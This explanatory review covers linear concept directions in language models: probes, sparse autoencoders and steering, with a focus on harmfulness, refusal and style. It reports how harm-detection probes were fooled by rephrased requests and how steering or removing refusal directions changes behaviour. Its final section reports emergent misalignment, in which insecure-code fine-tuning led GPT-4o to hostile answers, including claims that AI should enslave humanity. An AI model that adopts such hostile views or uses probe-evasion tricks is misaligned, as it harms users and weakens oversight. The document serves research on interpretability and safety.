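Researchers train networks specifically to produce style embeddings. An ordinary language model has had no such training, but its activations may still contain a direction for formality or harmfulness. The simplest candidate is the difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Researchers also use this difference for steering.

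### How a topic gets into the direction

Suppose that harmfulness and chemistry have perpendicular directions of length one, H and T. A harmful request adds H to the activation, and a request about chemistry adds T. In a labelled collection, 80% of the harmful requests concern chemistry, but only 20% of the harmless ones do. The average activation is then H + 0.8T for the harmful group and 0.2T for the harmless group. Subtracting gives

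H + 0.6T

which is 31 degrees away from H, because the tangent of the angle is 0.6.

This error is easy to miss because the contaminated direction can still classify every example correctly. A harmless chemistry question scores 0.6, a harmful request on another subject scores 1, and a harmful chemistry request scores 1.6, so a threshold of 0.8 separates the harmful requests from the harmless one. It makes mistakes when requests vary in how harmful they are. A request with half a unit of harm and no chemistry scores 0.5, which is lower than the harmless chemistry question.

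Matching the data removes the error. If chemistry makes up the same share of both groups, T cancels in the subtraction and leaves H. But this requires knowing what to match, and a perfect match may be impossible for harmfulness because it is defined partly by a request's content.

A trained probe can reduce the error without matched data because it also accounts for how much activations vary within each group. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes a standard formula for this, the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each coordinate of that difference by its within-group variance. In the example, chemistry has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within each group. If harmfulness has a variance of 0.04, the discriminant is H/0.04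 + 0.6T/0.16 = 25H + 3.75T, about 9 degrees from H. Some of the topic remains because topic helps predict harmfulness in this collection.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created this problem in a language model. Their dataset covered ten concepts, and about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. A direction computed from the averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up 72% of its squared length, compared with 26% in the example above. Their method keeps only the part of this direction along which examples of the target concept vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little. This lowered the cosine to 0.071 without topic labels.

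The unwanted factor can also be a preference for one answer rather than a topic. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that classified whether one sentence contradicts another. They succeeded on contradictions almost exactly when they answered "contradiction", so the difference between successes and failures mainly captured a preference for that answer. The paper suggests balancing the successes and failures by class.

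### How well probes detect harmful requests

Punctuation nearly caused the same problem in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). Every harmful prompt in one standard dataset ended with a full stop, and almost none of the harmless prompts did. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before studying the activations.

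The study covered 12 small models from four families, each in three versions: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one with the refusal direction removed. Using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, the best method found directions that separated the two with a mean AUROC of 0.982. Removing the refusal direction changed the score by at most 0.003, which fits steering experiments in which harmfulness and refusal behave as distinct concepts.

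A direction can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful requests. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the directions caught an average of 79.7% of harmful ones. The plain difference of means had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%. Directions from one version of a model also did not always work well on another. The difference of means from the base version of Gemma 3 caught 17.5% of harmful requests in the instruction-trained version, compared with 75.1% for a newly computed direction.

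Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, are much more sceptical of such probes. Theirs were over 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but detected between 0 and 30.5% of harmful requests from another dataset, HarmBench, depending on the model and training data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% on the original datasets, so high accuracy there did not require understanding harm.

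Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they classified 83 to 100% as harmless. Like chemistry in the earlier example, phrasing was entangled with harmfulness in the training data, because the harmful examples shared a pattern that the harmless ones lacked. The results show that the probes learned this pattern, but the model may still represent harmfulness in a way that better-matched examples would reveal.

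Llorente-Saguer's directions did transfer to HarmBench, with an average AUROC of at least 0.961. Part of the disagreement may come from the different measures used. If every score in a new dataset falls by the same amount, all the harmful requests can drop below the old threshold and still rank above the harmless ones. Accuracy then falls sharply while the AUROC stays high. The training data also differed. Some of Wang and colleagues' probes were trained to separate forbidden questions from ordinary instructions, so they may have partly learned to recognise questions.

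### One harmfulness direction or many

Before computing a direction, a researcher has to reduce the activations of a prompt's tokens to a single list of numbers. Max pooling takes the highest value of each entry across the tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the last token's activations. For two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (1, 4), max pooling gives (3, 4) and last-token pooling gives (1, 4).

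In the four instruction-trained models, Llorente-Saguer found that these two choices produced harmfulness directions about 73 degrees apart from the same prompts and layer. Each direction also detected harmfulness in activations pooled the other way, with an AUROC between 0.91 and nearly 1. Random directions in spaces this large are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the two probably share something. But it isn't clear that either is the model's own direction for harmfulness. Max pooling can produce a list, such as (3, 4), that the model never computed at any token.

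Llorente-Saguer next tested how much of the signal lay along each direction by deleting the difference of means and fitting a new direction to what remained. The mean AUROC fell to 0.598 with max pooling and to 0.780 with last-token pooling. Deleting the last-token direction from max-pooled activations changed the AUROC by at most 0.020. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each pooling method concentrates the signal along a different direction.

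The fall in AUROC is weaker evidence that harmfulness is concentrated in one direction than it looks. Deleting the difference of means makes the two groups' averages equal, so by Belrose and colleagues' theorem linear classifiers can do no better than guess on the same data. The AUROC would therefore fall a lot even if harmfulness were spread over many directions. It can still stay above 0.5 because it depends on how the requests are ranked. Suppose every harmless request scores 0, while three quarters of the harmful ones score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a harmful request outranks a harmless one 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

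In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harmfulness into 55 subconcepts, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons. They trained a linear probe for each on Llama 3.1 8B, using ten prompts about the subconcept and ten harmless ones. They then computed the smallest number of perpendicular directions that account for 95% of the probes' total squared length. This number, the effective rank, was one in every layer except the second-to-last.

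Subconcepts can still differ when the rank is one. If every probe combined a shared part of length one with a separate perpendicular part of length 0.23, the shared direction would account for about 95% of the total. The probes also used the same harmless examples, so anything that distinguished the harmful collection from those examples, including its phrasing, would appear in all 55 probes and lower the rank.

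Shah and colleagues also deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe, which was still highly accurate. The new probes reached a rank of one in every layer only when the required share dropped to 84%. This result seems to conflict with Llorente-Saguer's because the two tests delete different things. Shah and colleagues deleted the direction of the probe's weights, as iterative nullspace projection does. This can leave the group averages far apart, so a new probe can be accurate even if the model has no second harmfulness direction.

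Neither study settles how many directions harmfulness has. Both show that one direction can capture most of the linear difference between two particular datasets, but this difference may include more than harmfulness. On new datasets, Shah and colleagues' probes averaged only 60 to 65% accuracy. The ten words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe at one layer included "terrorism" and "security", but also "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

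### Style axes from repeated samples

Researchers studying style may not know which concepts to label. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, looked for styles without labels by having a model answer each prompt 30 times with some randomness. Content should vary less among answers to the same prompt than across different prompts. They averaged the activations over each answer, used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these averages varied most, and kept the top two for each prompt. A second language model named each direction by comparing texts generated with the activations pushed one way and the other along it.

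To check the names of the axes, Mallavarapu and Gu asked people which stylistic controls they would like for each of 20 prompts, and collected 245 requests. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered axes matched a request. The axes covered 43.6% of the styles each person asked for, close to the maximum of about 51.7% for a method that offers only two axes. When the same analysis was applied to embeddings of the finished texts, only 38.4% of the axes matched a request, so the activations were more useful than the wording alone.

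On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, precision dropped to 35.3%, because the directions of greatest variation mostly reflected structure and formatting. Style may have had its own directions among those with less variation, which Mallavarapu and Gu did not examine. Their method looks for whatever varies most, not for styles that vary separately. If longer answers also tend to be more formal, one axis will combine length and formality. The study did not control for length or formatting, and it counted names as matching if a text-comparison model gave them a similarity of at least 0.65. It therefore supports the claim that useful styles are easy to find in some models, but not that each axis contains only one style.

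### Features that split and features that go missing

Sparse autoencoders also need no labels, and they can find thousands of features instead of two. Each feature has a direction, which could be used to read off a concept such as formality or harmfulness. However, training the autoencoder to use few active features can divide concepts in unexpected ways.

In feature splitting, a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a small l. Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces and combine them.

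Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. This feature did not activate on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter from the same activation. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction included a small component of "starts with S", and it activated about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributed about as much of that concept.

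This happens because the sparsity penalty grows with the total strength of the active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and "short" adds both to the activation. Two features of strength 1 reconstruct the activation with a penalty of 2. One feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it just as well with a penalty of 1.41. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the combined feature never indicates the wrong letter. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it absorbed the other. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

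If the same thing happened with harmfulness, a general feature for harmful requests could fail to activate on requests about nerve agents because a narrower feature for nerve agents had absorbed those cases. The general feature would look convincing on the examples that activate it most but still miss some of the most serious requests.

Dorrell (2026) proved in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary of this kind never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active. Separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would break this rule if both responded to the word "short". The objective can therefore cause splitting and absorption even if the network itself represents both the general concept and the specific one.

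A larger dictionary can also combine concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for each input, or nine combined features, such as "blue square", with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the second option, which has no feature for blue alone. Similarly, a dictionary could have features for formal complaints and casual invitations but none for formality.

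Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Adding certain features from a large dictionary to a small one also improved the small one's reconstructions, so the small dictionary had missed some information entirely. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, because they found no size that gave complete and indivisible features.

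### Whether a dictionary is unique

Two training runs can produce different dictionaries even when the dictionary size is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. They therefore describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

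Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The smaller dictionaries and the different language model may explain some of the gap. They also used a fairly loose standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.7, which allows directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

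The features that reappeared in nearly every run mattered most for reconstructing activations and predicting text. Those that rarely reappeared tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Yet these unstable features covered much the same region of activation space from run to run, so they were not just noise. The runs seem to have produced different axes for that region, as with the rotated mixtures of formality and anger. Averaging or combining runs can make a dictionary more stable, but agreement between runs does not show that its features match the model's own concepts.

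Knowing the directions may not be enough either. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary can be perfectly stable and still allow more than one way to break the same activation into features. Suppose three features have directions of length one at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane. One unit each of the first and third features produces the same activation as one unit of the second. The ambiguity disappears if the directions in every small group of features are nearly perpendicular to each other, but this condition becomes harder to meet as the dictionary grows.

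### Overlap that depends on which features occur together

Two overlapping features can cause confusion only when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore propose measuring interference as

cosine × frequency × magnitude

- The cosine measures how much the two feature directions overlap.
- The frequency is the share of inputs on which both features are active.
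- The magnitude is the average product of their strengths on those inputs.

Two features with a cosine of 0.6 do not interfere if they are never active together. A pair with a cosine of only 0.1 has an interference of 0.1 if both features are active together on 20% of inputs with a magnitude of 5. Costa and Tolooshams found that in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the overall overlap between directions increased over the course of training, while interference fell from its peak. Training had reduced the overlap mainly between features that were active together.

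An average can still hide a rare problem. If the pair with a cosine of 0.6 occurred together on one input in a thousand, again with a magnitude of 5, its interference would be 0.003, but on that input the interaction would be 3, six times as large as for the other pair. This matters for harmfulness because dangerous combinations of concepts may be rare. Costa and Tolooshams suggest reporting the three parts separately as well as multiplying them. Their measure describes the features an SAE has learned, so splitting and absorption can change it. It also does not measure whether an interaction affects the model's output.

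### Why a readable direction may go unused

A probe can read information that the model's later layers don't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers that both rise with harmfulness, and the next layer reads only the first. A probe that reads only the second can be perfectly accurate, even though changing that number would have no effect on the model. This could realistically happen with the full stops in Llorente-Saguer's data, which a probe could detect almost perfectly even if the model didn't use them to recognise harm.

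Showing that a probe fails after a direction is deleted does not solve this problem. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studied failures on medical questions, deleting three of 4,096 directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while deleting random directions had no effect. But the drop disappeared when the directions came from one half of the data and the test used the other half. Steering along the directions also did not reliably change the model's behaviour, so there was no sign that the model depended on them as the classifier had.

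Even when a concept does affect the output, the best direction for reading it may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions ranging from near the Fisher discriminant to the plain difference of means, and compared their steering effects when each disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The discriminant gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same group vary widely, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. But moving from one group to the other may involve changes along those same directions, so a probe can improve by leaving out something that steering needs.

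## Whether steering one concept leaves the others in place

Steering can reveal effects that a probe at the same layer misses. Suppose a direction tracks formality perfectly, but steering along it also makes the model's letters angrier. The anger may appear only after later layers have processed the change, so a researcher has to measure other concepts after those layers to find it.

### A test with four known concepts

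Mueller and colleagues built the fullest version of this test. They used a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that assembles sentences through random choices, to write about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence had four labels:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

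They could also correlate two of the concepts by repeating certain sentences, for example so that sentences about science were more often positive.

The researchers trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and steered with three of them. These were a standard SAE, which they call a ReLU SAE; a Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input; and the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of texts.

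The SAEs did well on tests of reading concepts from their features. Most features predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers recovered all four concepts almost perfectly. The main flaw was feature splitting, since a classifier generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance on a concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might change its target concept too little but would not affect the others.

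For each value, such as "science", the researchers picked the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They set this feature to five times its highest activation in the training data and ran the rest of the model. They added back the part of the activation that the SAE could not reconstruct, so that any change came from the steering. Probes on the final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. Log-odds are another way to write a probability, with 50% written as 0 and 90% as about 2.2.

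The selectivity of a feature is

|change in the target value| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

If steering "science" raises its log-odds by 2, and the changes in voice, tense and sentiment add up to 4, the selectivity is 0.5. The sum leaves out the other domains, because a sentence that becomes more scientific has to become less like news or fantasy. A score above 1 means the target changed more than all the values of the other concepts combined. The table gives the mean selectivity for each kind of SAE, with a weak (0.1) or strong (0.9) correlation between two of the concepts.

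| SAE | Pythia, weak | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The means run from 0.25 to 0.84. At 0.25, the unwanted changes add up to four times the wanted one, but that total is spread over many values. For "science" there are seven, so the average unwanted change would be 57% as large as the wanted one. At 0.84 it would be 17%. Some features did much better than the mean, and the best reached 1.29, so a few concepts could be steered fairly cleanly.

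Strengthening the correlation did not make steering consistently less selective. In four of the six comparisons, selectivity was slightly or clearly higher with the strong correlation. However, the correlation affected only the data for the SAEs. The language models had already been trained, so any links between science and sentiment that they had learned from ordinary text were present in every condition.

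The sparse shift autoencoder had no clear advantage either, although it is the only one of the three with a proof that it can recover concepts. The proof covers the activations at one layer, but selectivity also depends on how later layers process them.

### Effects that add up and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the spillover occurs because features interact in the later layers, and found almost no interaction. They steered two features separately, added the effects, and compared the total with the effect of steering both at once, using strengths from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum. The sums predicted between 98% and 100% of the variation in the combined effects.

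The effects of steering two features can add exactly even when each feature changes both concepts. Suppose that steering "science" raises the log-odds of science by 3 and of positive sentiment by 1, while steering "positive" raises the log-odds of science by 0.5 and of positive sentiment by 2. If the effects add, steering both raises science by 3.5 and positive sentiment by 3. Effects add in any linear computation, whether or not it mixes the concepts. Showing that two features do not interact therefore does not show that either concept can be changed alone.

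If the effects also grew in proportion to steering strength, steering a second concept could cancel the spillover. In the example, steering "science" at full strength and "positive" at minus half strength would leave sentiment unchanged and raise science by 2.75. Mueller and colleagues did not test negative steering, and many SAE features cannot take negative values.

The size of the push makes the selectivity scores harder to interpret. Suppose a feature never exceeds 4 in ordinary text, and a later neuron multiplies it by 0.2, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. The feature never activates this neuron in ordinary text, because 0.2 × 4 − 1 is negative. Steering the feature to five times its maximum, or 20, raises the neuron's output to 3. Any concept that depends on the neuron will then change, even though a smaller push would not have affected it. The final-layer probes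 may also be less accurate on activations unlike those they were trained on.

The additivity results are somewhat reassuring, because thresholds like this would often make the combined effect differ from the sum of the separate effects. But the selectivity scores come only from the strongest setting. They are good evidence that steering a feature that tracks one concept can change others, and weaker evidence about how much a small edit would change. The choice of feature may also matter. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues' finding that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

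### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers want some spillover between concepts. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to connect harmfulness to refusal, so steering toward harmfulness should produce more refusals even if the model represents the two separately. To test whether they are separate, researchers can check whether steering each concept also has effects that steering the other doesn't.

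Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, ran this test on chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared the activation at the last token of the user's request with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers that chat software adds after the request.

Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so the informative cases are the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model accepted was closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations clustered by whether the model refused, and the same request was closer to other accepted requests.

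Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. The low cosine is weak evidence by itself that the two concepts are separate, because the directions come from different tokens. Llorente-Saguer's two directions both represented harmfulness, yet they were 73 degrees apart, a cosine of only about 0.3.

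Steering models by adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made them refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the two directions by counting refusals. They instead asked the models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The normal answer for a request about making a cake is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of a request, and that the refusal direction mostly triggers refusal without changing that judgment.

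The second half of this conclusion is less secure, because a refusal might also use the word "No". A direction that favours such words would keep the answer at "No" even if the model's judgment changed. An example in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides supports this explanation. Asked about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". The direction probably favours the word "No" rather than making the model consider bomb-making harmless.

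A reader raised a related objection in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the work. The reader argued that if steering towards refusal produces the answer "No", the model has answered the question instead of declining to. The researchers replied that the direction seems to work fairly shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

Steering with the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse a harmless request, but also makes it answer "Certainly" when asked if that request is harmful. A direction that only favoured negative words could not do both, so the harmfulness direction must carry something besides refusal.

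This separates harmfulness from refusal, but not from the content of requests. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. We would expect this if what a request is about is part of what makes it harmful.

### Emotional tone and personal style

Most studies of steering use another model to score the results. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, had people score them instead. They built a style vector for each of six emotions from differences of means on labelled Reddit comments. They then added the vectors at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, and collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people.

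A steering strength of about 0.15 reliably made the intended emotion stronger and kept the text comprehensible. Once other factors were set aside, steering accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings for disgust and 54% for fear, but only 4% for surprise. Surprise had 5,839 labelled comments, while disgust and fear each had fewer than 900, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the weak result for surprise.

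Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, regardless of what is said. People noticed the effect of steering, but they rated only the emotion and comprehensibility of each text, not whether its message had stayed the same. The study therefore leaves open how much the content changed. For example, a model could make a restaurant review more disgusting by mentioning a cockroach, which would change what the review says. Comments that express disgust also tend to be about disgusting things, so the vector may contain some of their subject matter, just as the harmfulness direction in the earlier example contained chemistry.

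Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, measured meaning as well as style. Their task was to rewrite a text in a particular author's style, which combines many habits. They took a sample of the author's writing and had a language model rewrite it with one aspect of its style reversed, for example by replacing figurative language with literal language. They then subtracted the rewrite's activation from the sample's to get a direction for that aspect.

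Some rewrites changed another aspect of style more than the intended one. GPT-4.1 scored how much each rewrite had changed six aspects. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites for vocabulary and 93.5% for tone, but in only 63.5% for perspective and 25.5% for structure. Picking an aspect at random would give about 17%. A writer can swap a word without changing the rest of a sentence, but reorganising an argument tends to change its tone, syntax and wording too. Some of the directions therefore already combined several aspects of style before the researchers steered with them.

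The aspect directions all pointed broadly the same way. After Tran and colleagues removed the largest shared component, 60% of the pairs had a negative cosine, meaning that the two remainders pointed in partly opposite directions. The remainders were on average 63% as long as the original directions.

Some of this conflict follows from the arithmetic of removing a shared part. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but removing their shared part, (3, 0), leaves opposite remainders, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Steering with the remainders gives better evidence that they matter. The researchers used Wegmann and colleagues' style embeddings to score how well the output matched the author's style. Steering with the shared part alone scored 0.267. Adding the remainders raised the score to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. The remainders without the shared part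 scored below zero.

Steering along the original direction for one aspect therefore also moves the text along the part that all the aspects share. Tran and colleagues call this part the authorship backbone, but acknowledge that it may partly come from the model that wrote the rewrites. Each direction comes from comparing the author's sample with a text by that model, so any habit the model shows across its rewrites would appear in every direction.

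Stronger steering made the output match the author's style better until the strength reached about 0.5. Beyond that, the output became much less similar in meaning to the original text. The best strength varied from text to text, so searching for it separately for each text balanced style and meaning better than any fixed value did.

### Why some vectors work better than others

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) notes that a steering vector that works on average may have almost no effect on some inputs and push others in the wrong direction. To look for the causes, Braun studied steering vectors for Llama 2 7B using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality.

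Each steering vector is an average of differences between paired activations, and it worked more reliably when those differences were similar. The differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have the average (1, 0), which is close to both. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but it is far from both. Vectors also worked better when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

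Changing the form of the training prompts produced steering vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. This fits the earlier result that steering vectors are not identifiable.

The form of the prompt also matters when a steering vector is applied. The stress tests in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) changed how a request was presented but not what it asked for, for example by encoding it in base64, and steering often became weaker. A vector whose effect depends on the form of the prompt has not isolated a concept from everything else in the text.

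Stronger steering can overcome a weak effect, but it risks damaging the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covered 50 behaviours and scored coherence at 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when researchers prompted the model to show the behaviour instead. The score for staying on topic was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 with two kinds of prompt.

This damage can look like entanglement. A model that starts repeating itself will also seem less expert, less thorough and less polite, whichever concept was steered. To test fairly for spillover, researchers have to use pushes that keep the text coherent and check that a random push of the same kind does not have the same effects.

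### Side effects across many behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) met both conditions. The researchers studied 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and taking the initiative, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. About 50 of the behaviours in each model responded properly to steering. For each of these, the researchers found the range of steering strengths that did not damage the text, then generated answers at five strengths within it. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.

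Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The side effects grew fairly steadily with steering strength, so they are unlikely to have come only from extreme settings. Their number varied with the behaviour being steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

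One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. Some of this is unavoidable, since a much shorter answer can't keep every explanation. But answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects, and about half of the significant ones remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern. Similarity between the behaviours' written definitions was also a very poor predictor of which ones would change together.

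The effects were often asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two steering vectors cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The best version of the cosine measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction also did not mean that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

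Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by treating the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. Their forecast is

(Wv) · r

- v is the steering vector for the first behaviour.
- W is a linear map, learned from ordinary text, that estimates how activations change over the next few layers.
- r is the list of probe weights for the second behaviour at the later layer.

An example shows how this can produce opposite signs. Suppose W changes nothing. Thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe weights (1, −1), while disclosing uncertainty has the steering vector (0.6, 0.8) and the probe weights (0.5, 0.5). Steering thoroughness changes the reading for disclosing uncertainty by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Steering disclosing uncertainty changes the reading for thoroughness by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The cosine between the two steering vectors is 0.6.

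Among the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method predicted their direction correctly 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted their size less accurately. All these results depend on a language model's scores. A second model agreed closely with the first, but Ong and colleagues report that blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of 15 headline behaviours.

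Side effects can also differ from one model to another. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three models, using 18 datasets. Steering to reduce one kind of hallucination, in which a model contradicts or goes beyond the text it was given, shifted Gemma 2 2B's political leaning to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Across the models, the political shifts from hallucination steering ranged from 28% leftwards to 25% rightwards. A developer who checked for this side effect in one model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another.

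Weak steering could also change other behaviors. Attempts to reduce bias achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, yet they changed hallucination rates in two of the models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, reducing stereotyped answers could make the model agree more often with openly toxic statements. Reasoning changed much less, by under 2% on average.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this limit, hallucination steering became more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the intended target reduced the side effects without eliminating them. This conditional steering worked poorly for bias because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary ones.

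Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tried to explain which effects spread. They represented each behaviour by a two-dimensional subspace instead of a single vector. The main experiment used five categories of request that models tend to refuse, including copyright infringement and deception. The researchers removed one category's subspace from the activations and measured, for every category, how the model's preference between two fixed answers, "refuse" and "comply", changed.

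Removing a category's subspace changed other categories nearly as much as the category itself. In Llama 3 8B, the average change was 3.71 in other categories, 4.06 in the category itself, and 0.013 for random subspaces. The effects were again asymmetric. Strong spillover occurred mainly when two subspaces overlapped and the removed one was also closely aligned with the model's final decision. Overlap alone predicted the size of the effect poorly, and how well it did so varied across the larger models.

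These figures probably overstate how entangled the categories are. All five categories share the decision to refuse or comply, which is also what the test measured. Sharma and colleagues filtered out the directions most closely tied to that decision before they measured overlap, but left those directions in the subspaces they removed from the activations. Removing one category's subspace could therefore affect the others even if everything specific to deception or copyright were separate.

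Steering a model towards one behaviour does not always produce others. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour left a second at 0% at every layer and strength tested, though each setting had only ten questions with one answer each, so the test could have missed a low rate. After fine-tuning had linked the two behaviours, steering towards the first did produce the second. Whether steering affects other behaviours can therefore depend on a model's earlier training.

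## Whether fine-tuning can change one value or trait alone

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. It continues training on a smaller set of examples, and is the usual way to give a model a lasting habit or value. The examples show the behaviour the developer wants, such as answering tenants in a formal style, but usually don't show how the model should behave in other situations, so the model may also change in ways the developer did not intend.

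### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

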